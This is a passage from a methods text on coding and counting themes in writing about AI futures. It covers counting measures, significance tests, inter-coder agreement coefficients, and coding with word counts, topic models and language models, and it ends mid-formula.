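The simplest count is presence per text, the number of texts in which a code appears at least once. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) uses this count, with 28 yes-or-no questions for each of 36 documents. The main alternative is a rate, usually mentions per 1,000 words.

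The two measures can rank the same texts in opposite orders. In this invented example, a coder has ten codes for the post-AGI economy, one of which is shared gains:

| Measure | 1,000-word essay | 10,000-word essay |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gains present? | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions of shared gains | 4 | 10 |
| Mentions of shared gains per 1,000 words | 4 | 1 |
| Economic codes present, out of ten | 3 | 8 |
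| Mentions of all economic codes | 6 | 20 |
| Mentions of all economic codes per 1,000 words | 6 | 2 |

Shared gains is present in both essays, but the short one mentions it at four times the rate. Across all ten codes, the long essay covers more of the economy, with eight codes present to the short essay's three, but the short essay spends more of its space on the economy, with six mentions per 1,000 words to the long essay's two.

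Recording only whether a code is present favors long texts. Suppose that every 1,000 words have a 20 percent chance of mentioning shared gains. The code will then appear in 20 percent of 1,000-word essays and in 89 percent of 10,000-word essays (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even though the long essays are no more likely to mention the subject in any given 1,000 words. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing texts of similar length, such as contest entries written to the same word limits, or by coding extracts of equal size.

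Rates can understate an assumption's importance. An author can state an assumption once and build 10,000 words on it, yet it would have a lower rate than a slogan repeated in every paragraph. It is therefore usually better to record whether an assumption is present, and to use rates to measure emphasis.

Both measures depend on small rules that researchers should publish. Counting mentions requires a rule for whether three consecutive sentences about a national fund are one mention or three, and recording presence requires a rule for whether a passing remark is enough. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* used instructions to skip themes that a paper touched on only in passing, which probably reduces the advantage of long texts.

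### Denominators and weights

A percentage also depends on what the researcher divides by. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* is a well-known example from outside AI. Of the 11,944 abstracts it covers, 32.6 percent endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. That share rises to 97.1 percent when the 66.4 percent of abstracts that took no position are excluded.

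The same choice arises with shared gains. If 12 of 40 essays state or imply the assumption, 4 contradict it and 24 leave it out, then 30 percent of all essays and 75 percent of those that take a position make the assumption. A headline of "75 percent of essays" would mislead readers unless it mentioned the 24 that leave the assumption out.

Studies sometimes calculate percentages from less than the full sample with little mention of it. Kieslich and colleagues asked their writers whether a legal duty to disclose the use of AI would change their stories, and they did publish counts for this question. Thirteen content creators, or 34 percent, expected the duty to be highly effective. But 13 out of all 41 creators is 32 percent, so the base must have been about 38 answers. The other groups' percentages imply about 39 developers and 33 consumers, for a total of roughly 110 people out of 119.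 The effect is small here, but it would be larger in *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of teenagers' posts about AI, which excluded 1,241 of 12,324 posts from its theme analysis because they had too little context. A theme found in 2,000 posts would account for 16 percent of all the posts or 18 percent of the usable ones.

Percentages can also add up to more than 100 when themes overlap, as they do in *Particip-AI* (2024). For that study, 295 people named tasks that AI might revolutionize, and 67.8 percent of their answers concerned fields such as medicine or education, while 40.7 percent concerned kinds of support such as data analysis. The same people had earlier listed an average of about 3.5 uses of AI each. If researchers calculate percentages out of all the uses listed, someone who lists ten counts ten times as much as someone who lists one.

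Weights make that influence explicit. Suppose one executive wrote 8 of 14 company essays and six others wrote one each. The theme of shared gains appears in four of the first executive's essays and in one of the other six. Counting essays equally gives 5 of 14, or 36 percent. Counting executives equally gives 21 percent, because the first executive's eight essays are combined into a single score of one half. Counting essays equally is right for a study of what companies publish, while counting executives equally is right for a study of what executives think. Researchers can also weight a theme by its prominence in each text, though someone must then judge prominence.

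Other weights correct for uneven sampling. If a researcher codes all 20 finalists from a contest with 144 entries, plus a random 31 of the 124 losing entries, each of those 31 stands for four entries. If shared gains appears in 14 finalists and 8 of the sampled losing entries, the estimate for the whole contest is (14 + 8 × 4) / 144, or 32 percent. Without the weights it would be 22 of 51, or 43 percent, because finalists make up too much of the sample.

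### How much can twenty texts show?

In an invented comparison of typical size, a coder finds shared gains in 14 of 20 contest finalists (70 percent) and 5 of 14 company essays (36 percent).

A confidence interval shows how imprecise such a percentage is. The standard textbook version, called the Wald interval, works badly with few texts. If no text contains the theme, it even runs from 0 to 0 percent, as if a small sample had proved that the theme never occurs. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, compared several alternatives and recommended two for small samples, one of which is the Wilson interval. For a share *p* of *n* texts, the Wilson interval is

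(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With *p* = 0.70 and *n* = 20, the interval is centered on 67 percent and extends about 19 points either way, from 48 to 85 percent. The finalists might therefore come from a population in which slightly less than half of all texts contain the theme, or from one in which more than four fifths do. The interval for the company essays is wider still, at 16 to 61 percent, and the two overlap.

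Fisher's exact test compares the two groups. The theme appears in 19 of the 34 texts. If the labels "finalist" and "company essay" were shuffled at random among those texts, always with 20 finalists, exactly 14 of the texts labeled "finalist" would contain the theme in 4.2 percent of shuffles. The test adds the probability of every other result that is at least as unlikely, which here means 15 or more (0.9 percent) and 8 or fewer (2.9 percent). The total is the p-value, about 0.08. Chance alone would therefore produce a split this unusual in about one shuffle in twelve, so even a gap of 34 points is weak evidence of a real difference. It also isn't evidence that the groups are the same, because the sample is small. If the true shares were 70 and 36 percent, a researcher would need roughly 35 texts of each kind for an 80 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05.

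One coding decision can move a result this small across the usual threshold of 0.05. If the coder had found the theme in 15 finalists, p would be 0.035, compared with 0.16 for 13 finalists. The rule for borderline passages can therefore matter as much as the choice of test, and researchers should check whether their conclusion holds when they recode the doubtful texts the other way.

Kieslich and colleagues describe content creators as somewhat more skeptical of the disclosure duty than the other groups. Eleven of about 38 creators thought the duty would have no effect, compared with 5 of about 33 news consumers. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.25, so this difference could easily have arisen by chance.

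All these calculations assume random sampling, which is rare in studies of AI futures. A Wilson interval describes the error that arises when a researcher draws texts at random from a much larger population. Neither the finalists nor the famous company essays are random samples. The claim that 70 percent of these 20 finalists contain the theme has no sampling error, because the coder has read them all. But if the 70 percent is used as an estimate for everyone who writes about AI, the interval leaves out the error from how the texts were selected, which may be the largest error.

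Some researchers defend the interval by treating the texts as one outcome of a process that could have produced others, such as the same contest held a month later. That is reasonable if the process is stable and the texts are independent, but they are not independent when authors borrow from each other. It is safer to treat the interval as the minimum uncertainty. If chance could easily produce a gap under ideal sampling, the gap deserves little confidence under worse conditions. Even a gap that passes this test may come from the brief or the judges.

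Testing many codes makes false positives likely. If two groups of texts don't differ on any of 20 unrelated codes, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance is often lower in practice, because Fisher's test has a false positive rate below 5 percent when groups are small, and because codes tend to occur together. But a researcher who tests 20 codes and reports only the one "significant" gap may well be reporting a chance difference.

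One common correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Another, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value that falls within its limit counts as a finding, along with all the smaller ones. *AI Is Turning Too Human* used the Benjamini–Hochberg method when testing whether each of eight themes had become more or less common over time.

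Suppose eight tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.017, 0.03, 0.045, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Five are below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first three, and Bonferroni keeps only the first.

Neither method can correct for tests that a researcher ran and didn't report. Even with the shared-gains code alone, a researcher can look for a gap in several ways, by counting only "stated" or adding "implied", and by dividing by all the texts or only by those that take a position. Choosing among these versions after seeing the results is equivalent to running many tests. Researchers can guard against this by naming one main comparison in advance, or by exploring half of the corpus freely and testing what they find on the other half. With 34 texts, the second approach would leave only 17 for testing, which is very few.

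## How do we know whether two readers would code a scenario alike?

In the comparison of 34 texts, recoding one finalist was enough to move the p-value across 0.05. A result this sensitive depends on who coded the texts, so researchers need to know how often a second reader would have chosen the same code.

### Three measures of agreement

In this invented example, Ana and Ben read the same 100 contest entries and record whether AI stays under human control in each. Both find the theme in 90 entries, but not in the same 90:

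| | Ben: present | Ben: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: present | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Ana: absent | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of entries that both readers code the same way, which here is (85 + 5) / 100, or 90 percent. The figure is easy to understand, but some of that agreement could be luck. If Ana and Ben had each marked 90 of the 100 entries "present" at random, both would have marked "present" on about 81 entries (0.9 × 0.9) and "absent" on about one (0.1 × 0.1), so they would still have agreed on about 82.

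Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

where *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when readers agree on everything, 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. For Ana and Ben it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. They achieved less than half of the agreement that was available beyond chance.

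Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form for two readers and a yes-or-no code:

alpha = 1 − (*n* − 1)*d* / (*n*₀*n*₁)

Here *n* is the number of codes assigned (two per text), *d* is the number of texts the readers coded differently, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of "absent" and "present" codes. Ana and Ben assigned 200 codes, 20 "absent" and 180 "present", and disagreed on ten texts. Alpha is therefore 1 − (199 × 10) / (20 × 180), or 0.45. It is slightly higher than kappa only because the formula uses *n* − 1 instead of *n* to correct for small samples.

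Alpha also works with more than two readers, with missing codes, and with ordered scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

### Themes that nearly every text contains

Kappa and alpha are much lower than 90 percent because the theme is so common. Chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, so the readers could exceed chance by at most 18 points, and their ten disagreements reduced that margin to eight. If the theme had appeared in half of the entries, chance would have produced 50 percent agreement, and the same ten disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.80.

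Contest entries contain many themes like this because the brief calls for them. Ben agrees with 85 of Ana's 90 "present" codes for the theme, but with only five of her ten "absent" codes.

When two readers agree on most codes but have a much lower kappa, statisticians disagree about which figure is misleading. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* covers four pairs of clinicians who diagnosed schizoid personality disorder. The pairs agreed on 88 to 100 percent of cases, yet one pair's kappa was only 0.565. The statistician Kilem Gwet attributes this to the way kappa estimates chance agreement. It treats all of the readers' codes as possible guesses, but readers who mark 90 entries "present" mostly do so because the theme is there. Gwet argues that chance agreement on a choice between two codes should never exceed 50 percent.

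Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps kappa's formula but sets *E* to 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of "present" codes. For Ana and Ben, *E* falls to 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) also favor AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, for which three evaluators rated the quality of 57 clinical trials.

Raw agreement can be high even when one reader hasn't read the entries. If Ana marks all 100 "present" without opening them, and Ben reads them and still finds the theme in 90, they agree on 90 percent. Kappa is then zero, but AC1 is 0.89, slightly higher than when Ana read the entries.

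| 100 entries | Both present | Both absent | Split | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme in about nine tenths | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Theme in about half | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No shared "absent" codes | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Ana marks everything "present" | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

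*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case like the one where the two readers never both chose "absent". Kappa is negative in that case, while AC1 stays close to the raw agreement.

Part of the dispute is about what "reliability" means. Two readers might agree on 90 of 100 texts while giving almost all of them the same code. Their score should be high if reliability means agreement, but not if it means that people can rely on the codes to tell texts apart, because codes that barely vary contain almost no evidence about whether the readers can do that. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, holds that the coefficients indicate agreement and accuses him of changing the definition over the years.

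The better figure depends on what the researcher wants to report. Ana and Ben both found the theme in 90 percent of entries, so their codes support that estimate fairly well. But the codes are poor evidence of which entrants left out human control, because the readers agree on only five such entries and dispute ten. Publishing the four counts with the researcher's preferred coefficient lets others judge both uses.

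### How high is high enough?

Krippendorff usually asks for an alpha of at least 0.80 and accepts values between 0.667 and 0.80 for tentative conclusions. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta trace the 0.80 to a comment on practice in his 1980 textbook. He observed there that correlations between hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is lower. Computational linguists later applied the figure to kappa and to very different uses of data. The cutoffs are conventions drawn from experience, so there is no mathematical reason to accept 0.81 but reject 0.79. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual for coding software, lists 0.667, 0.80 and 0.90 as possible minimums.

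Other conventions are more lenient. The popular Landis and Koch scale would label Ana and Ben's kappa "moderate", although an alpha of 0.45 is well below Krippendorff's lowest cutoff. Researchers can't solve the problem by putting AC1 on the same scale, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

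Even Krippendorff's alpha can fall above or below 0.80 for the same codes, depending on whether they are treated as ranked. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four people code 12 items, with a few codes missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the codes are treated as unordered categories and 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, because near misses then count as smaller disagreements. The values in the shared-gains codebook could be ranked from "contradicted" through "absent" and "implied" to "stated", so researchers should decide whether to treat them as ranks before calculating alpha.

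Kappa is also uncertain because the sample is small. The 95 percent confidence interval for Ana and Ben's kappa runs from about 0.16 to 0.73. Kappa would have risen to 0.59 if they had agreed that the theme was absent from two more entries, one that only Ana had coded as "absent" and one that only Ben had. ATLAS.ti recommends coding enough material to expect at least five chance agreements for each code. Ana and Ben can expect only one for "absent". They would need 500 entries to expect five, but the Future of Life Institute's whole contest had only 144 teams.

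Disagreements between coders can also follow a pattern that a high coefficient doesn't show. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known labels, added coding errors, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. Random errors had little effect, even when kappa was low. But when the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to do the same, so it looked more accurate than it was when tested against their codes. Where the real relationship was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.80.

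A high overall kappa can hide disagreement that changes a comparison between contest entries and company essays. Suppose Ana and Ben code 100 of each for the theme of shared gains. They agree on every contest entry, finding the theme in 50. Ana also finds it in 50 of the essays, but Ben finds it in only 30 of those 50 and in no others. They agree on 180 of the 200 texts, and kappa is 0.80. Yet Ana finds the theme equally often in entries and essays, while Ben finds it more often in entries, by 20 percentage points. Calculating kappa separately for each kind of text would have revealed the problem, since it is 1 for the entries and 0.60 for the essays.

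### Why readers disagree more about latent content

Readers usually agree more on manifest codes than on codes that require inference, because they have less to decide. To code the year a scenario is set, two readers only have to find it. To code who has the power to divide the machines' earnings, they must notice the relevant detail, infer something from it, and judge whether the inference is strong enough to count. If they agree on each step 95 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, they agree on all three only about 86 percent of the time (0.95³).

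Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, says coders disagree because they interpret the documents, the instructions or both differently. Clearer instructions can specify what "implied" means, but careful readers will still disagree about a text that supports two readings.

Researchers can raise agreement by replacing a latent code with a manifest one. For example, readers could record whether the word "tax" appears instead of judging whether the owners of the machines give up income willingly. Two readers would then agree almost perfectly, but their coding would no longer show whether the owners were willing.

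An average can hide low agreement on a latent code. If nine manifest codes each have an alpha of 0.95 and one latent code has an alpha of 0.40, the average is almost 0.90. A researcher whose main finding rests on the latent code should publish that code's alpha separately.

### Training, double coding and adjudication

Coders can train on the practice texts that the researcher uses to try out the codebook. They then code a fresh sample independently, because the practice texts show only how well they agree on cases they have already discussed.

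In double coding, two people code the same texts independently. They may code the whole corpus or only a sample, which should be random and varied enough to include the difficult texts. If agreement on the sample is high enough, one person often codes the rest. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of computing papers that use scenarios, used this approach to choose its papers. Two authors screened abstracts in rounds of 50 until kappa reached 0.94, and one author then screened the remaining 355. Stopping after a good round can slightly overstate agreement, since a round may go well by luck, but 0.94 is high enough that this matters little.

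In adjudication, the coders discuss each text they disagreed on, or a third person decides how to code it. This usually improves the final data, but the researcher must calculate agreement beforehand. Ana and Ben could reach 100 percent agreement by talking through their ten disputed entries, but that figure wouldn't show whether two other readers would code the entries alike.

Krippendorff sets stricter conditions than most studies meet. Coders should work only from the written instructions, and anyone with similar qualifications should be able to replace them. Choosing close acquaintances as coders, training them in ways the study doesn't document, and settling doubts by consensus all inflate agreement. Researchers who code with their own codebook are especially likely to agree for reasons that aren't written in it, because they spent months discussing what it should mean. A better test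 is to give the codebook to people who had no part in writing it.

A researcher working alone can at least recode some texts after a few weeks to measure stability, which is how consistently one person codes over time. Stability is weaker evidence than agreement between people, because one person can repeat the same idiosyncratic reading each time.

### The objection from interpretive research

Some qualitative researchers reject agreement between readers as a standard. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, hold that analysts create themes by reading a text with particular knowledge, interests and experience, rather than finding themes already in it. On this view, the analyst's subjectivity is a resource, and the appropriate safeguard is to reflect on how it shaped the reading and explain this to others.

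Braun and Clarke argue that agreement between coders may show only that they were trained to read the same way. The need to agree can also push researchers toward shallow codes, because a second reader might miss the most perceptive reading of a story. They consider a single analyst acceptable and think a second can help by suggesting other readings, but they see no reason to measure how often the two agree.

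By contrast, Cleveland State University's *Reliability vs. Validity* (2025), a teaching handout on measurement, calls a measure "no good" if only one person can carry it out.

The main reply is that readers will treat published counts as measurements. An analyst can argue that company essays present future income as an inheritance, quote the passages, and let readers judge. But if the analyst writes that 28 of 40 essays do so, readers may compare that figure with 12 of 40 contest entries in another study and conclude that executives think differently from contestants, when the two analysts may just have interpreted the texts differently.

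*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) combines critical discourse analysis with numerical scores for 14 texts by technology executives and investors. The scores depend on one person's coding of individual sentences, so they can't show whether a second reader would code the texts alike. Pérez-Urbina calls them heuristics rather than objective measures and uses them to pick passages for closer reading. That use is reasonable, but a reader who sees the texts plotted on a chart may forget the warning.

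When Kieslich and colleagues call some themes frequent and others rare, they are making the same kind of claim as if they had given numbers, and they rely on other readers finding the themes in roughly the same stories. Their list of 50 impacts doesn't need that agreement, because it shows only that the ideas exist. Braun and Clarke's objection is therefore persuasive for studies that offer an interpretation, but much less so for studies that also report how common something is.

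### When readers agree and are wrong

Two coders who follow the same bad rule, such as marking every mention of robots as "unemployment", can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If they both read a machine translation that turns "might" into "will", they will both record a forecast that the author never made. Coders with the same background may also make the same wrong assumption. Two economists might both assume that a household's "share" comes from a tax when the author meant common ownership, and a third economist who agreed with them would not make that reading more correct.

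*Instant Futures* (Kloetzer and Kloetzer, 2025), a study of students' short stories about a familiar place 30 years from now, shows how coding can be reliable without being valid. One of its codes, named after the film *Wall-E*, covers dead and polluted worlds. Coders could agree on every such story and still be wrong that science fiction inspired it, since the students wrote the stories in an environmental psychology course, which could have inspired them instead. The researchers admit that the names are somewhat arbitrary. After coding the stories, they also read notes in which some students explained their inspirations, to look for anything important they had missed.

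Krippendorff uses "accuracy" to mean agreement with a trusted standard and notes that such a standard is rarely available. For a scenario's hidden assumptions, the closest substitute is often the author's own explanation, though authors can misremember or fail to notice what they took for granted. Researchers can also ask people from different backgrounds to code the same texts. If these coders agree, a shared prejudice is less likely to be the reason.

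### What studies of AI futures report

The table shows what four studies report about their methods. Only Barnett and colleagues give an agreement coefficient, and it measures agreement on which abstracts to keep, not on what the papers contain. For the content, three of them discussed their definitions until they agreed, but this does not show how often they would have applied those definitions in the same way. They link to their coding documents, so a critic can check individual decisions.

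| Study | Material | Coders | Agreement | Open coding files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | 59 computing papers that use scenarios, 21 of them mainly about AI | Two authors for screening; three agreed on the content definitions | Kappa of 0.94 for screening; no coefficient for content | Linked |
| Kieslich and colleagues | 119 stories about generative AI and news | Two authors for 30 stories; one for the other 89 | No coefficient; authors settled the scheme in meetings | None linked |
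| Pérez-Urbina | 14 texts by technology executives and investors | One | None | None linked; the paper prints the codes and weights |
| Kloetzer and Kloetzer | 176 student stories, not specifically about AI | Two | No coefficient; coders discussed 58 stories before fixing the codes | None linked |

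## Can software and language models code scenarios reliably?

Each of those four studies used at most three coders, who can read only a limited number of texts carefully. Software can process thousands, so researchers are tempted to use it for coding instead. They can count words, group words into topics, or have a language model apply the codebook, and each method is prone to different errors.

### Counting words

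In a word count, a researcher lists the terms that stand for an idea, and a program counts the matches and divides by the length of the text. Anyone who repeats the count gets the same number. But *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) points out that rules this mechanical usually sacrifice validity.

A word list for shared gains might include "basic income", "redistribution" and "dividend", but none of these appear in the line about machines that do the work while every household gets its share of their earnings. Adding "share" would catch that line, but also share prices, market shares and shared kitchens. Word lists also don't separate past from present. A narrator in 2045 who recalls the hunger of the 2030s uses the same word as one living through it, and "hunger is over" would still be coded as hunger.

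Word counts work best for manifest content with fixed wording, such as whether an entry names a particular country. They can also find passages for a person to read.

### Topic models

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, without a list from the researcher. The most common version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The program starts by assigning every word in the corpus to a topic at random, then revises the assignments one word at a time. The chance of assigning a word to a topic is proportional to

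(how much of the text already belongs to the topic) × (how common the word is within the topic)

Suppose the program has assigned 60 of a report's words to an economic topic and 20 to an energy topic, and that "grid" makes up 1 percent of the economic topic and 5 percent of the energy topic. Multiplying each count by the matching percentage gives 0.6 for the economic topic and 1.0 for energy, so the program assigns "grid" to energy with a probability of 1.0 / 1.6, or about 63 percent. Real software adds small constants so that every topic remains possible. After many passes through the corpus, the topics stabilize, and the program lists the typical words for each topic and the share of each text that belongs to it. The researcher chooses the number of topics beforehand and names them afterward.

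Topic models ignore word order. "People own the machines" and "the machines own people" contain the same four words, so a topic model treats them as identical, though they describe opposite futures. The model can show that two scenarios both discuss ownership, but not who owns what in each.

Rosa, Gudowsky and Repo (2021), in *Sensemaking and lens-shaping*, used a topic model to compare how experts and citizens write about the future. Their corpus was 16 foresight reports, which are studies of possible futures meant to inform policy. Only one came from citizens. It was the product of CIMULACT, a European project that ran from 2015 to 2018 and turned citizens' visions of a desirable future into advice on research funding. The researchers tried between 12 and 50 topics, found the results consistent, and settled on 20. Eight topics showed the clearest differences:

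| Topic, as the researchers named it | Citizen report | Average of the other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Food and energy systems transformation | 47.7% | 8.3% |
| Public services using data | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Multi-level EU development | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Challenge driven research | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Global economic change | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| National intelligence for governance | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Developing new materials | 0.7% | 7.7% |
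| National economic growth | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Rosa and colleagues conclude that experts stress economic and technical opportunities while citizens care more about social needs. With only one citizen report, though, the model can't separate what citizens want from what CIMULACT asked them about. Some averages also leave out reports that focus heavily on one topic. For example, one omitted report, on European regions, devotes 62.2 percent of its text to EU development. Including it would raise the other reports' average for that topic from 1.4 percent to between 5 and 6 percent, close to the citizen report's 6.2 percent.

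The topic names also make the results look more precise than they are. The typical words of the "food and energy" topic include "development", "research", "education", "make" and "part", so the 47.7 percent doesn't mean nearly half the citizen report is about food and energy. The "national intelligence" topic combines "intelligence" with "people", "countries" and "internet". Rosa and colleagues, who knew the reports well, interpret it as data gathering for national security, but from the word list alone, "intelligence" could just as well come from "artificial intelligence".

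The researchers checked the model against an earlier comparison of the same reports by human readers. Of the 16 subjects the readers had highlighted, 13 fit one of the four topics the model found prominent in the citizen report. This suggests that the topics describe the citizen report reasonably well. It doesn't confirm that they distinguish it from the expert reports, because the readers had picked subjects that the expert reports shared or covered well. Two of the three subjects that didn't fit were calls for empowerment. The researchers acknowledge that topic models handle such value-laden content poorly, and a student of hopeful AI futures would probably want to code it.

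The human comparison took nearly eight person-months, while the topic model took less than one, including text preparation and analysis.

Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, used text analysis deductively, starting from the futurist Jim Dator's four types of future: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. An algorithm extracted material for each type from documents about the future, and the researchers developed it into four full narratives. In a case study on the futures of work, they found that the method saved a lot of time and produced rich detail for each type. But they chose the types in advance, so the case study can't show that writing about work falls into those four groups. A program designed to fill a "collapse" category may find material for it even if few writers in the corpus expect one.

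Their method is mainly a tool for writing scenarios. *Generating Futures from Text. Scenario Development using Text Mining* (2014) presents another such tool, which summarizes publications to find influences that a scenario should cover. Both tools can suggest codes for a codebook, but neither measures how accurately software codes finished scenarios.

### Coding with a language model

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can work directly from a codebook. The researcher splits a scenario into passages, then prompts the model with one passage at a time and the codebook entry, and asks for a code and a supporting quotation. A short program converts each answer into a value. The researcher then combines the values for all passages, perhaps by counting a theme as present if at least one passage states it.

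A language model's output depends on word order, negation and context, so the model can distinguish a scenario in which people own machines from one in which machines own people. It can also match a paraphrase to a definition, which a word count can't do.

Gradoselskaya, Zheltikova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Analysis of Future-Oriented Discourses*, used a GPT-5-class model and other software to interpret 41,307 Russian-language posts about the future. A clustering program grouped posts with similar wording and timing into "information waves". The researchers attributed these waves to institutions and treated the remaining posts as users' natural reactions. They report that institutions promote competing visions, while users express fear and distrust. They describe expert coding of the clusters but no hand-coded sample to test the model's interpretations. Sorting posts this way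 may also exaggerate the contrast between institutions and users, because a hope that many users copied from each other could be mistaken for an institutional wave.

Nakamura and colleagues ran the most useful recent test of accuracy. They took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three authors and 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, coded the texts separately, using the same instructions.

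Current models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the seven studies where the authors agreed most, their average alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.61. Twelve of the models agreed with the authors at between 0.47 and 0.64, and only the oldest did worse. In the other seven studies, the authors' alpha was 0.28, and the same twelve models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

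Matching a human coder isn't always good enough. The authors' alpha reached 0.667, Krippendorff's lowest cutoff, in only three of the 14 studies. It was 0.87 for negative campaigning but slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric, which requires more judgment. The authors had deliberately skipped training and discussion, so a trained team would probably have been more reliable. For latent themes in AI scenarios, a model could match a human coder and still be unreliable.

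Nakamura and colleagues revised their codebook for one of the harder concepts, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the authors rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

Some codes remain difficult for models even with a good prompt. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) finds that models could not reliably replace a human coder, and that all did very poorly on the code for an unclear answer. Models may also struggle with the value "absent" in the shared-gains codebook.

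Small errors also add up in long scenarios. If a model wrongly finds shared gains in 2 percent of passages and its errors are independent, a 100-passage scenario without the theme has an 87 percent chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Under the "at least one passage" rule, a single false match is enough to code the whole scenario as containing shared gains. Researchers can reduce this error by checking the quotations behind each positive code. They should also measure accuracy on whole texts, because it can be low even when accuracy on single passages is high.

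### How the model and prompt can change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied how coding errors affect a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 coding tasks with 18 models and several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human codes and again with each set of model-generated codes. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

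Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, an average of two error rates. GPT-4o's codes produced a significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where human codes showed none, and missed or reversed the difference in 36 percent of the cases where human codes showed one. The risk of a wrong conclusion was only about 5 percent for detecting humor but above 65 percent for some models on ideology and framing, which are closer to what researchers want to know about AI futures.

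A researcher who wanted to show a difference could have found a model and prompt that produced one for 94 percent of the hypotheses where none existed. With only the seven best models to choose from, the share was about 70 percent.

All 18 models are weaker than today's best, so the 31 percent may overstate the current risk. The human codes also contain errors, and a result can lose statistical significance without changing much. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee correct conclusions. One combination of model and prompt scored 93 percent on a standard accuracy measure and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Errors distort results most when they are more common in one of the groups being compared.

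Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often the machine codes led to wrong conclusions. This seems to contradict Nakamura and colleagues, who found that models struggle with the same texts as people. One likely reason is that Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which the human coders disagreed, which removed many of the ambiguous cases. They also measured errors in conclusions, while Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on individual texts.

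Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the results. In one test reported in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. The invented gap between contest finalists and company essays was 34 points, so a 28-point shift in one group could account for most of it. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes measuring "inter-prompt reliability", the stability of the codes across prompts that mean the same thing. A researcher could run five versions of the shared-gains prompt and publish all five results.

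Publishing a plan in advance helps less than usual when a language model does the coding, because the researcher can try every prompt on an existing model before writing the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests committing to a prompt and then running it on the next suitable model released. The paper tests this on two tasks known to have no real effect. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. Of the setups that produced a false effect on one model, 74 percent in one task and 73 percent in the other failed to do so on the next. The rest produced a false effect again, so the method doesn't remove errors that successive models share.

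Researchers often skip much simpler checks. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) found 50 measurement tasks that used language models in 27 papers from leading journals. For 29 of the tasks, researchers named the concept they were measuring in a word or short phrase without defining it. For eight, they reported no validation.

### Correcting the count by hand

Suppose a model finds 90 percent of the texts that contain a theme and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. If the true share is *p*, the model reports

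0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

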